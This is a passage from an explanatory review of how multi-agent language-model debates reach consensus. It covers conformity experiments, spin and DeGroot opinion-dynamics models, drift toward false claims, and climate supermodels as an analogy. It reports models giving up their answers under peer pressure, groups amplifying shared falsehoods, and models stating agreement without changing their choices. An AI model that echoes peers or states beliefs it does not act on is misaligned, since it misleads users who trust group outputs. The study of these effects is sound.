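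When a member reported strong agreement after a peer pushed back, it changed its answer in all 35 cases with available choices in the GPT-only groups and in 55% of cases in the mixed groups.

 These concessions were rare, so members changed their answers in only 4% to 5% of turns overall.

Qian also ran a version in which one member had secret instructions to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other member then reported leaning towards disagreement in 76% of replies, up from 26%, but changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the secret instructions. The opposition weakened that member's support for its own reasons. On a seven-point scale, Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its earlier statement fell from 6.8 to 5.5.

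One explanation is that seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more likely to stick to it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 46% when it saw only the question, and 93% once the discussion included its own answer. Qian measured both with the model's reasoning turned off, so the 46% may understate the probability the model would have given its choice after reasoning.

Hao and colleagues found frequent changes, but they used an older model and kept only questions on which its copies disagreed. Qian's totals, by contrast, include members who started with the same answer as their peers and had nothing to conform to. The forced opposition is better evidence of resistance, but the opposition came from a single peer whose original answer was still visible, which is much weaker pressure than a unanimous group.

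How firmly an agent holds its starting position probably matters too. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues simulated more than 2,500 debates on contentious topics and found that agents told to start from the centre later took sides. A model may likewise give up a settled view on women's education less readily than a date it recalls unreliably.

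Opinion questions are useful for studying influence because they have no right answer, so a model that changes its position cannot be correcting a factual error. They can also show how far a model's words differ from its choices, which matters for any aggregator that works from the transcript, since a model may agree politely without changing its choice. But they cannot provide an error rate, because keeping an opinion under pressure is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Qian's results do not show whether the same models would keep a correct factual claim or abandon a false one.

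### How a slight leaning becomes a consensus

A group can become nearly unanimous even when each member has only a slight preference. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a spin model, a physics model of magnets. Each atom in the model points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random. Okawa replaces the atoms with debaters choosing between two options, and the heat with sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is.

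Give one option the value +1 and the other −1, and let *m* be the average of the members' choices. If everyone picks the first option, *m* is 1, and if they split evenly, it is 0. The share choosing the first option is (1 + *m*)/2. In each round, a member's total pull towards that option is *Jm* + *h*, where *h* is its own leaning and *J* is the strength of its peers' influence. It chooses the first option with probability

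*P* = exp[β(*Jm* + *h*)] / (exp[β(*Jm* + *h*)] + exp[−β(*Jm* + *h*)])

Here β is one divided by the temperature, so a low temperature makes the member follow the stronger pull almost every time. The member's average choice is *P* − (1 − *P*), which simplifies to the hyperbolic tangent of β(*Jm* + *h*). In a large group of identical members, chance differences cancel out, and the average in the next round is

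*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[β(*J m*(*t*) + *h*)]

To find the threshold, suppose members have no leaning, so *h* is zero. An even split then stays even. If chance gives one option a small lead, the next lead is about β*J* times as large, because tanh *x* is close to *x* when *x* is small. The lead therefore shrinks toward zero if β*J* is below 1, but if β*J* is above 1, it grows until the tanh curve flattens and the group is close to agreement.

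If β is 1 and each member has a slight leaning of 0.05, members acting alone choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time. With *J* = 0.5, the group settles where *m* = tanh(0.5*m* + 0.05), which is near 0.10, so about 55% choose it. With *J* = 1.5, *m* starts at 0.05, rises to 0.12, 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55 over the next four rounds, and settles near 0.88. About 94% then choose the favoured option, although each member's own leaning is still 0.05.

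Under the same equation, a group can also settle on the option its members lean against. With *J* = 1.5, if slightly more than 55% of the opening answers happen to favour that option, *m* falls to about −0.83 and about 92% of members end up choosing it. Members who lean slightly towards the truth could therefore settle on a false answer because too many of their opening answers happened to be wrong.

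To model a debate, Okawa adds up the influence of every peer a member can see. The threshold for lock-in becomes λ*z*/*T* = 1, where λ is the pull of one peer, *z* the number of visible peers and *T* the temperature. Lock-in should therefore be more likely with more conformist models, more visible peers or a lower temperature. Estornell and Liu's theorem also predicts that larger groups of copies settle on the dominant view, but through inference rather than noise.

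The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. One member switching answers moves *m* by 0.18 in a group of 11 and by 0.67 in a group of three, so chance can push a small group into or out of agreement on either side of the threshold. In Okawa's simulations, agreement rises gradually in small groups and more steeply in larger ones. Most debates have between three and ten members, so the risk is likely to increase gradually, and a setting just below the threshold is not reliably safe.

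### Tests on investment advice and judging

Okawa first had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommend how to invest $10,000 in a diversified portfolio. The copies exchanged proposals over seven rounds, and Okawa ran the debate 50 times at each temperature. At temperatures below about 0.5, an initial preference for American assets quickly became a consensus, and the portfolios earned lower returns relative to a global index. Higher temperatures weakened the bias. The returns cover only about five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, so they are weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

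In the judging test, groups of six copies of GPT-3.5 or six copies of GPT-4 compared 148 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair written by each model. At low temperatures, the groups came to prefer their own model's responses within a round or two. This reduced the GPT-3.5 groups' agreement with human judgments. Of Okawa's experiments, this one comes closest to measuring factual accuracy, because the human judgments serve as an answer key.

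A low temperature can produce agreement without any influence between members. In the equation, setting *J* to zero leaves *m* = tanh(*h*/*T*). At a temperature of 0.1, a leaning of 0.05 then puts 73% of members on the same side before they have read anything. Growth in the bias from round to round is therefore better evidence for the theory than the final level of agreement.

Okawa ran more controlled tests with choices that had no right answer, such as picking the symbol O or I, or assigning a task to Jane or John. Members saw one another's choices but no arguments, and Okawa could adjust their leaning by making one option more likely in the model's output. Across several model families, even a weak leaning made groups nearly unanimous at low temperatures, and showing each member the choices of fewer peers weakened the consensus.

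The equation also fitted the changes between rounds well. The estimated λ was positive for Llama and DeepSeek models, as conformity requires, but negative for the GPT models. A negative λ means that members move away from their peers' choices, which would weaken a shared leaning. So either the consensus among GPT-4.1 Nano copies has another cause, or the fitted λ does not measure their conformity properly.

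### Mixing different members

If members have different thresholds, the group responds less sharply. Suppose half the members in the earlier example have *J* = 1.5 and the other half *J* = 0.5. If we average their two tanh curves, the group settles near 0.43, with about 72% choosing the favoured option, compared with 94% in a group made up only of the more conformist members.

Okawa tested this with GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 in groups of three. As Okawa varied the leaning, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Okawa estimated the equation's parameters from the single-model groups alone, and the equation then predicted the mixed results closely. This is a stronger test than fitting the equation to the mixed results themselves.

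Varying the temperature within a group of copies had a similar effect. Okawa used six copies at temperatures of 1.4 to 1.6 for investment advice and ten copies at 1.3 to 1.7 for judging. Both groups showed less bias and performed better than copies that all had the same temperature. Different models do not necessarily defer to one another in a fixed order. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that one model defers to another only under specific conditions.

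### From bias to factual error

Okawa measured bias, and any strong consensus in the controlled tests counted as biased because neither option was correct. On a factual question, members' knowledge also pulls them towards the right answer, and the theory includes this pull as a separate part of *h*. If +1 stands for a false claim, *h* is the members' bias towards that claim minus this pull.

The model predicts that debate will usually amplify a falsehood only when the misconception outweighs members' knowledge, so that they would choose the false claim more often than the true one even on their own. The false claim that a seahorse emoji exists is a likely example. When knowledge outweighs the misconception, conformity usually strengthens the right answer, unless too many members happen to start with the wrong one.

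The models must also lean towards the same false claim. If three models each invent a different birthday, they have no shared leaning to amplify, although one may still adopt another's date. The models must then influence one another strongly enough, at the temperature in use, to pass the threshold, which is gradual in a small group.

Finally, the equation assumes that peers have the same influence whether they are right or wrong. Hao and colleagues found that right answers were modestly more influential, and the difference may be much larger on questions where members can check an argument. A direct test would estimate members' leanings from their opening answers to factual questions, estimate their influence from one set of debates, and then predict how often new debates end in a false consensus. It would also need some members to reconsider their answers alone, because changes they make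 without hearing from peers could otherwise be mistaken for influence.

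## What consensus theory predicts, and where it fails

In the spin model, members choose between two options, while an older theory of group opinion deals with degrees of belief, such as a model's credence in a claim. It predicts the group's final opinions from the members' initial opinions and how much attention they pay to one another. The theory was developed to describe people, and language models depart from it in ways that matter for false claims.

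### Three rules for combining opinions

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, trace the simplest rule to work by J. R. P. French in 1956 and Morris DeGroot in 1974. In the DeGroot model, each member repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, its own included. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*, then

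*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)

No weight is negative, and each member's weights add up to 1. The opinions can be any numbers, including subjective probabilities, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) note in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*.

Suppose three models give a claim credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, all three move to 0.4 after one round and stay there. If each model instead keeps half the weight on its own opinion and splits the rest between the other two, they move to 0.35, 0.375 and 0.475. Each later round removes three-quarters of their remaining distance from 0.4, so they still converge there. If all three give half their weight to the third model and a quarter to each of the first two, they agree on 0.475.

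Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull towards each member's first opinion. Each member gives a weight *g* to its first opinion and 1 − *g* to the weighted average of current opinions. With *g* = 0.5 and equal weights, the three models settle at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.55, halfway between their opening credences and 0.4. They never agree, because the pull never fades. When every member has such a pull, the group reaches consensus only if its members agreed at the start.

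Hegselmann and Krause studied bounded confidence, where each member averages only the opinions within a set distance of its own. If three models start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and that distance is 0.2, the first two meet at 0.25 and the third stays at 0.7. If the distance is 0.5, all three meet at 0.4.

### Why agreement is not evidence of truth

Under all three rules, opinions never leave the range of the opening opinions. Let *M* be the highest opening opinion. A weighted average of numbers that are all at most *M* is also at most *M*, so no opinion exceeds *M* after one round, and the same argument covers every later round. It also works for the lowest opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule adds a model's first opinion to the average, but that opinion is in the range too, and bounded confidence only leaves some opinions out. The opinions of the three models in the example would therefore stay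 between 0.2 and 0.7, however many rounds they ran.

None of the equations has a term for whether the claim is true. If three models start with credences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 that a seahorse emoji exists, averaging with equal weights brings all three to 0.94. The models then agree, but the averaging has added no evidence about whether the emoji exists.

When each member receives as much total weight as it gives, the group's average opinion never changes. The martingale theorem of Choi and colleagues similarly predicts that a debater's expected credence doesn't change.

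### When averaging does find the truth

Repeated averaging can work very well if the errors in the initial estimates are independent. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study large networks whose members each start with a noisy estimate of a true value and then follow the DeGroot rule. They call this naive learning because members average what they hear without working out where it came from.

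In the long run, everyone holds the same weighted average of the opening estimates. The weight on a member's estimate is that member's influence, which is high if influential members pay attention to it. The influences add up to 1. If the opening errors have variance σ², the error of the final consensus has variance

σ²(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

where *s*ᵢ is the influence of member *i*. For 100 members with equal influence, this is σ²/100. If one member has a third of the influence, it is at least σ²/9, however many others there are. Golub and Jackson prove that the group's opinions converge to the truth as it grows if and only if the largest influence shrinks to zero.

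In a shorter version of the paper, Jackson and Golub give a simple test for networks in which attention is mutual and members weight their neighbours equally. As the network grows, the best-connected member's links must become a negligible share of all links. A star-shaped network, in which every other member exchanges opinions only with a central hub, fails this test. If each member also counts its own opinion as one link, the hub keeps about a third of the influence at any size. A small group that everyone else heeds, even indirectly, can also keep a share of the influence that does not vanish as the network grows.

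Fast agreement does not indicate accuracy. If all the other members copy one member, the group agrees after a single round and is exactly as accurate as that member.

The assumption that initial errors are independent and centred on the truth is doubtful for language models. If the models share a misconception, so that each one's credence in a false claim is 0.8 plus some random error, a large, well-balanced network will settle very close to 0.8.

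### Where models roughly average

Language models average in some settings. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, gave copies of GPT-3.5 random starting numbers between 0 and 100 and told them to agree on a single number, without saying how. Over 2,400 runs with two to eight copies, the final number was usually close to the average of the starting numbers. The copies had no reason to prefer any number, so averaging was an obvious choice. But in one run, a copy wrongly concluded that the others were all moving to 81 and moved to it, and the rest gradually followed.

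In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a language model spent 20 rounds discussing what kind of person "Noah" is. DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly, while Mistral Large fitted it poorly. But Noah was fictional, so the language models had no knowledge of him, and the prompt told them to combine the others' messages with their own opinions.

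The prediction does much worse on topics the models already know about. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The copies usually came close to agreement, but not on the opinion the DeGroot model predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.32 on average. When the researchers sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the predictions were right 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most members had started on the other side.

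Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, ran networks of 30 copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 on climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding to the classical rules a pull towards one fixed opinion, shared by every copy, cut the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. A pull towards each copy's own first opinion improved the predictions very little, although the prompts kept reminding each copy of its assigned stance.

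According to the fitted weights, a group's starting opinion can have little effect on its final one. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour), a group that starts at −1 should settle at 0.57 and one that starts at 1 should settle at 0.70. The shared opinion is not necessarily a belief, since, as Probine and colleagues point out, it may also reflect the prompts or the program that turned each message into a number.

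In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) also found that dialogues between models quickly approach a common end point. Training a model further on strongly opinionated statements, including misinformation, moved that end point to match the opinions in those statements.

### Credence that rises above every starting value

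A group can move outside the range of its opening opinions when its members are pulled towards an opinion that none of them has voiced. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) studied this in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, using medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer. Three copies of a model read a patient's symptoms, and each gave probabilities for its top five diseases from a list of 42. For five more rounds, each copy reread its own last answer and that of one neighbour, then revised its probabilities. They ran each of ten cases three times with each of three models, making 90 deliberations.

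In one deliberation, copies of Llama-3.1-70B started with credences of about 0.60 in the correct diagnosis, COVID, and rose to 0.93. No averaging rule can produce that. Pokharel and Dantu explain it with a hidden anchor, a private credence *b*ᵢ that keeps pulling copy *i* whatever its neighbour writes:

*x*ᵢ(*k* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*k*) + α[*x*ⱼ(*k*) − *x*ᵢ(*k*)] + β[*b*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ(*k*)]

The α term moves the copy towards its neighbour *j*, and the β term moves it towards its anchor *b*ᵢ. Setting β to zero gives the DeGroot model. Setting *b*ᵢ to the copy's first opinion gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

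Suppose all three copies start at 0.60 with an anchor of 0.95, and β is 0.34, about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated. The neighbours agree, so the α term is zero. Over five rounds, the copies move above their shared starting value and towards the anchor, reaching 0.72, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91.

A rise in credence in the right answer is not always meaningful. In about 75% of runs with each model, the highest credence in that answer exceeded every opening value by at least 0.02. But each run has three opening values and 15 later ones, so if credences fluctuated at random, the highest would come from a later round 83% of the time. Rises of more than 0.10 are better evidence, and they occurred in 77% of runs with Llama, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

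An equation with extra adjustable anchors will also fit past data better whether or not the anchors are real. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted each equation to two of the three runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. They scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average change, and negative for worse ones.

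| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases where the anchor predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The anchor clearly helps for Llama. For Qwen3-32B, it does better in most cases but has a slightly lower average score, so the evidence for it is weak. For gpt-oss-20b, it makes the results worse, although a single case accounts for nearly all of its average score of −0.94. Without that case, the anchor averages about zero and the DeGroot model averages 0.14.

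The estimated pull was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's anchors typically lay 0.33 beyond the opening opinions, compared with 0.10 for the other two.

Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model and one task. They infer the anchor from the answers and have not found it inside the model. Their scores for Llama on the COVID case are puzzling, because two tests they describe in similar terms give 0.81 and −0.12. An anchor can also pull a group towards a wrong diagnosis. Llama's groups moved the most and were the least accurate. They ended with the right disease on top in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

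### Updates that no average can produce

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured single updates directly. The study tested eight models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters on 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were popular falsehoods (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 had no settled answer. Each model saw a chat in which it appeared to have already stated a credence, such as 35%. It then read another participant's estimate, such as 65%, and gave a new credence of its own. The 73,080 exchanges covered every combination of seven credences for each side and four wordings of the message, plus a control with no message.

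Dhayalkar calculated the new credence from the probabilities that the model gave to every two-digit answer, which avoids the noise of sampling. The peer's influence is then

λ = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence)

If a model at 0.35 receives 0.65 from a peer and moves to 0.50, λ is 0.5, an ordinary average. If it moves to 0.80, λ is 1.5, and it has overshot its peer. If it drops to 0.20, λ is −0.5, and it has moved away from its peer. No set of non-negative weights that add up to 1 can reproduce the last two moves.

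In the table, drift is the average change in the two sides' mean credence after an exchange. Under an averaging rule with equal weights, every numerical column would be zero.

| Model | Outside the visible range | Away from the peer | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims | Simulated groups on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believe |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believe |
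| Qwen2.5-3B | 22% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 | Reject |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 | Mostly believe |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 | Mostly believe |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 | Reject |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 | Reject |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 | Reject |

Many updates outside the range are probably changes the model would have made without the peer. When Dhayalkar counted only updates that went against the model's own drift in the control, the share fell to between 4% and 13% for seven of the models, and to 38% for the smallest. The count of moves away from the peer is not corrected for this drift, so it may overstate how often models move away because of what they read.

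Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 copies of a model for eight rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest credence widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. The gap never widened under the DeGroot rule with the same starting points and encounters.

### How a small drift adds up

Suppose each step of a discussion raises the group's average credence by a constant amount *b*. After *T* steps, the average is

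*m*(*T*) = min{1, *m*(0) + *Tb*}

A group that starts at an opinion of 0.3 and drifts upward by 0.01 per step reaches certainty in 70 steps, because 0.7/0.01 = 70. A group that starts at 0.6 takes 40 steps. The starting opinion affects only how long this takes. If the claim is false, the group still becomes certain of it without anyone having offered evidence.

Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds to see what drift does in large groups, using a lookup table of the measured updates in place of the models. For four of the eight models, the groups came to believe the false claims regardless of how the agents were connected. This happened reliably with the two smallest Qwen models, which drifted up about as fast on false claims as on true ones, suggesting that they were agreeing with any claim. It happened in 83% of runs with Qwen2.5-7B and 88% with Gemma-3-4B.

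The formula does not explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B well, because their average drift on false claims was slightly negative. One likely reason is that the averages cover 15 false claims, while the group tests used only two. The two claims were that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. Drift may also vary with the group's current credence, which the formula ignores.

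In real groups, drift probably weakens as the average credence approaches its final value. If each step closes 2% of the distance between the average and an anchor at 0.8, a group starting at 0.3 again moves 0.01 in the first step, but it reaches only 0.68 after 70 steps and never passes 0.8. One small measured step is therefore compatible with very different outcomes. In real groups of 12, Qwen2.5-7B finished with a credence of 0.73 in the false claims and Gemma-3-4B with 0.79, both well short of certainty.

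Drift can also arise when agents put their beliefs into words. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents follow an explicit averaging rule but learn one another's beliefs from text that a language model writes. Each model distorted the beliefs differently, and the distortions accumulated. Groups that should have agreed on 0.50 ended at 0.44, 0.50, 0.01 or 0.15, depending on the model.

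### Whether the network matters

In Dhayalkar's simulations, network connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average credence. Among the real groups of 12, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The wording of messages also mattered more than the network. With the same numbers and connections, simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B ended at a credence of 0.61 when messages sounded unsure and 0.30 when they sounded certain.

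These results are weaker evidence against consensus theory than the study's title suggests. In the DeGroot model, connectivity determines how fast a group agrees. If thousands of members start with random opinions and none has much influence, the model predicts that any connected network will end close to its opening average, so connectivity should hardly affect the final average. The more serious problem for the theory is that the final average often had little to do with the opening average. For three of the eight language models, groups that started at 0.3 and groups that started at 0.7 finished in almost the same place.

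Yazici and colleagues found that the DeGroot model closely predicted how long their groups took to halve their disagreement in each network, but not where the groups ended up. This speed matters in practice because most debates stop after a few rounds. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) reports that neighbours in a network can agree with one another while the panel remains divided.

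### Larger models and stated beliefs

Dhayalkar's models are small, and they exchanged numbers without arguments. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested five much stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With all five, when an agent with a strong opinion met a neighbour with the opposite one, it moved towards the neighbour or stayed put. The two findings may be compatible, since Yang measured each model's typical response and Dhayalkar counted individual updates. A model can move towards its peers on average and still move away from them in a fifth of cases.

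Yang also tested whether groups average their views by starting them at different points and comparing where they finished. On debatable claims, such as those about remote work, groups of all four models tested averaged, but on settled facts the models differed. Groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that started with an average agreement of about 48 out of 100 with the claim that the Earth is flat finished about 46 points lower. Gemini 3.5 Flash groups finished where they had started. A pull towards the model's existing view is therefore useful when that view is right, because averaging alone would have preserved the error.

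The form of the exchange also mattered. When six agents wrote arguments to one another for four rounds, those in the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended within about five points of one another, while those in the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed about 60 to 75 points apart. DeepSeek had been the most responsive of the five models to a single neighbour's number, so a test with one peer can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a group.

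All these studies also rely on what the models state, either as a number or in words that a program converts into one. Qian notes that the classical models treat the opinion a member states as the opinion it holds. That assumption is doubtful for debaters like Qian's, which often reported strong agreement without changing their choices. Dhayalkar's method removes the randomness from a stated credence, but it cannot show whether the model would act on that number.

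Dhayalkar suggests checking a model's drift on known false claims before using it in a group. The check takes little compute, but Qwen2.5-7B's average drift would have passed it, and groups of that model still accepted the two claims tested. A designer would need to run the check on claims close to the ones the group will discuss, with messages worded as they will be in use.

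## What coupled weather and climate models suggest

Climate scientists also combine imperfect models that share some of their errors. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and uses physical laws to calculate how temperature, wind and moisture change over time. Many clouds and rising columns of air are smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate their effects, and different approximations lead to different errors.

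The usual way to combine climate models resembles a vote. Researchers run the models separately and average the results, sometimes giving more weight to the better models. Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions but not errors that the models share. It also weakens events that the models place at different times. If two models each produce a strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, but in different years, their average shows two weak ones.

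A supermodel combines the models while they are running. Each model regularly receives the others' current states, such as their temperatures and winds, and moves partway towards them before continuing. Researchers set the strength of these adjustments by training the combined system on past observations. Schevenhoven, Keenlyside and colleagues (2023), who review the method in *Supermodeling*, argue that the models can offset one another's errors before those errors spread to other regions and variables.

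### How chaotic systems synchronize

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference between two starting states grows until the two runs no longer resemble each other from day to day. Two weather models can still stay synchronized if each is continually adjusted toward the other's state, because the adjustments can shrink the difference faster than chaos increases it.

Take two identical copies of a chaotic system. On average, a small difference between them grows by a factor of e^λ per unit of time, where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. Now let each copy move towards the other at a rate of *C* times the gap between them. Both copies move, so the pull closes the gap at a rate of 2*C*, and a small gap grows at an average rate of

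λ − 2*C*

If *C* is greater than λ/2, small gaps shrink on average and the copies can synchronize, which means they follow nearly the same path over time, though that path is still chaotic.

Weather forecasters already use this effect when they keep correcting a running model with new measurements, which synchronizes the model with the real atmosphere. In a supermodel, each member is corrected toward the others' states in much the same way. This can keep the members close together, though models with different equations can never match exactly. Schevenhoven and colleagues report that exchanging temperature and wind was enough to synchronize versions of one global model, and that also nudging humidity and surface pressure disturbed the synchronization.

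### Three wrong models and a true system

The standard small example uses three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

*x*′ = σ(*y* − *x*)

*y*′ = *x*(ρ − *z*) − *y*

*z*′ = *xy* − β*z*

The prime marks a rate of change, and σ, ρ and β are fixed settings. Schevenhoven and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which one choice of settings served as the truth and three others as imperfect models of it.

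| | σ | ρ | β | Behaviour when run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 10 | 28 | 2.67 | Chaotic |
| Model 1 | 13.25 | 19 | 3.5 | Settles at a fixed point |
| Model 2 | 7 | 18 | 3.7 | Settles at a fixed point |
| Model 3 | 6.5 | 38 | 1.7 | Chaotic, but with swings that are too large |

At a fixed point, all three rates of change are zero. Model 1 comes to rest at *z* = 18 and model 2 at *z* = 17. Once they have stopped, any weighted average of the three outputs is model 3's output, rescaled and shifted by a constant.

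To build the supermodel, the researchers added connection terms to every equation. The first equation of model 1 became

*x*₁′ = σ₁(*y*₁ − *x*₁) + *C*₁₂(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *C*₁₃(*x*₃ − *x*₁)

Here *C*₁₃ sets how strongly model 3 pulls on model 1. With three variables and six directed pairs of models, there are 18 such strengths. The researchers adjusted them to minimize the distance between the supermodel's path and the true one, then fixed them. The three models synchronized on a chaotic path, and the average of their states traced almost the same shape as the true system did, even from starting points outside the training data.

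This works because strongly connected models in effect average their equations rather than their outputs. Averaging the settings of models 1 and 3 gives a σ of 9.9, a ρ of 28.5 and a β of 2.6, which are very close to the true values, although neither model is close by itself. Model 1 stops moving when it runs alone, yet it can supply half of a good mixture. Schevenhoven and colleagues note that a "bad" model can improve a supermodel if its behaviour complements that of the other models.

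The members' errors must be able to offset one another. If the models differ only in their settings, those settings must surround the true ones, so that some weighted average of them matches the true settings. If all three models had ρ below the true value of 28, no average with positive weights could reach it.

A supermodel can therefore correct some errors that appear in every member's output. In one experiment, four versions of a simplified global climate model were all warmer than the reference version that stood in for the real climate. Averaging their temperatures could not give a better result than the closest of the four. But their settings surrounded the reference settings, and the trained supermodel came much closer to the reference temperature.

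The trained connections can also remain useful when conditions change. *Simulating climate with a synchronization-based supermodel* (2017) joined two versions of the same simplified model. The supermodel's response to extra carbon dioxide was closer to the reference than that of either version or their average. In both experiments the reference, or "truth", was another simulation, so the researchers could make sure the members surrounded it, which nobody can check as directly for the real climate.

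### Two atmospheres and one ocean

Shen, Keenlyside and colleagues (2016) ran a test against real observations in *Dynamically combining climate models to "supermodel" the tropical Pacific*. They used two versions of an atmosphere model that differed only in how they approximated convection. When coupled separately to an ocean model, both versions produced two bands of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific, one on each side of the equator, where observations show a single main band. This error is common in climate models. In both versions, the tongue of cold water along the equator also extended too far west.

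Shen and colleagues then connected both atmospheres to a single ocean. The ocean received a weighted average of the heat, wind stress and fresh water from the two atmospheres, with a separate weight for each of these three quantities. An optimization program tuned the weights over more than 300 runs to match sea surface temperatures observed from 1948 to 1979.

| Set-up | Sea surface temperature error |
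|---|---|
| First atmosphere alone | 2.82 °C |
| Second atmosphere alone | 4.98 °C |
| Both, joined with equal weights | 3.76 °C |
| Both, joined with trained weights | 0.69 °C |

Joining the atmospheres with equal weights gave a worse result than using the better one alone, and the improvement came from training the weights. The 0.69 °C figure was measured against the same observations that the researchers used for that training, so it probably makes the supermodel look more accurate than it is. Rainfall is stronger evidence because it was not a training target. The second rain band largely disappeared, although parts of the South Pacific were still too wet. Shen and colleagues also tried many weighted averages of the separate models' outputs, and none performed comparably.

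Some trained weights were outside the range from 0 to 1. For heat, the first atmosphere had a weight of 1.21 and the second −0.21. Such weights can correct an error even when both models err in the same direction. If the true value were 100 and the models gave 110 and 150, the mixture would give 1.21 × 110 − 0.21 × 150, or about 102. This only works if one model is reliably further off than the other, and negative weights can make a supermodel unstable.

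The improvement was also local. The two atmospheres synchronized approximately over the tropical Pacific, where air and sea affect each other strongly, but not in the middle latitudes. There, their unrelated winds partly cancelled before reaching the ocean, and the simulation got worse.

A later supermodel connected three full climate models through their oceans. Schevenhoven and colleagues report that, with weights based on observations up to 2005, its temperature errors in 2006–2021 were smaller over most regions than those of the separate models' average. It also suppressed the double rain band that each model produced when run alone. Because this test covered years after the training period, it is better evidence that the benefits of training last.

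### One error with two causes

Duane and Shen (2023), in *Synchronization of Alternative Models in a Supermodel*, explain how combining two models with the same error could correct it. Both atmosphere models made the equatorial Pacific too cold, but for different reasons. In one, strong winds along the equator drew up too much cold water. In the other, cold water rose at the equator mainly because of a circulation driven by the wind pattern several degrees to the north and south. The trained supermodel mixed the winds before they acted on the ocean. Because the ocean does not respond in simple proportion to the winds, the resulting ocean temperatures were not a mixture of those in the two models.

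Duane and Shen think this matters most near critical states, in which a system switches irregularly between regimes. Near such a state, small processes that the models can only approximate have large effects. The tropical Pacific switches between warm El Niño and cold La Niña phases, and both models spent too much time in a cold phase with a divided rain band. The supermodel's mix of slow and fast temperature fluctuations was closer to the observed one, which fits this explanation.

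Duane and Shen also give a simpler example with two models of air flow in the middle latitudes. One model has no driving force, and the other has one that is far too strong. Neither produces blocking, a pattern in which the usual westerly flow stalls. After training, the coupled pair does produce it. No average of the separate outputs could, because the pattern is missing from both. Duane and Shen assert "without proof" that such cases are common.

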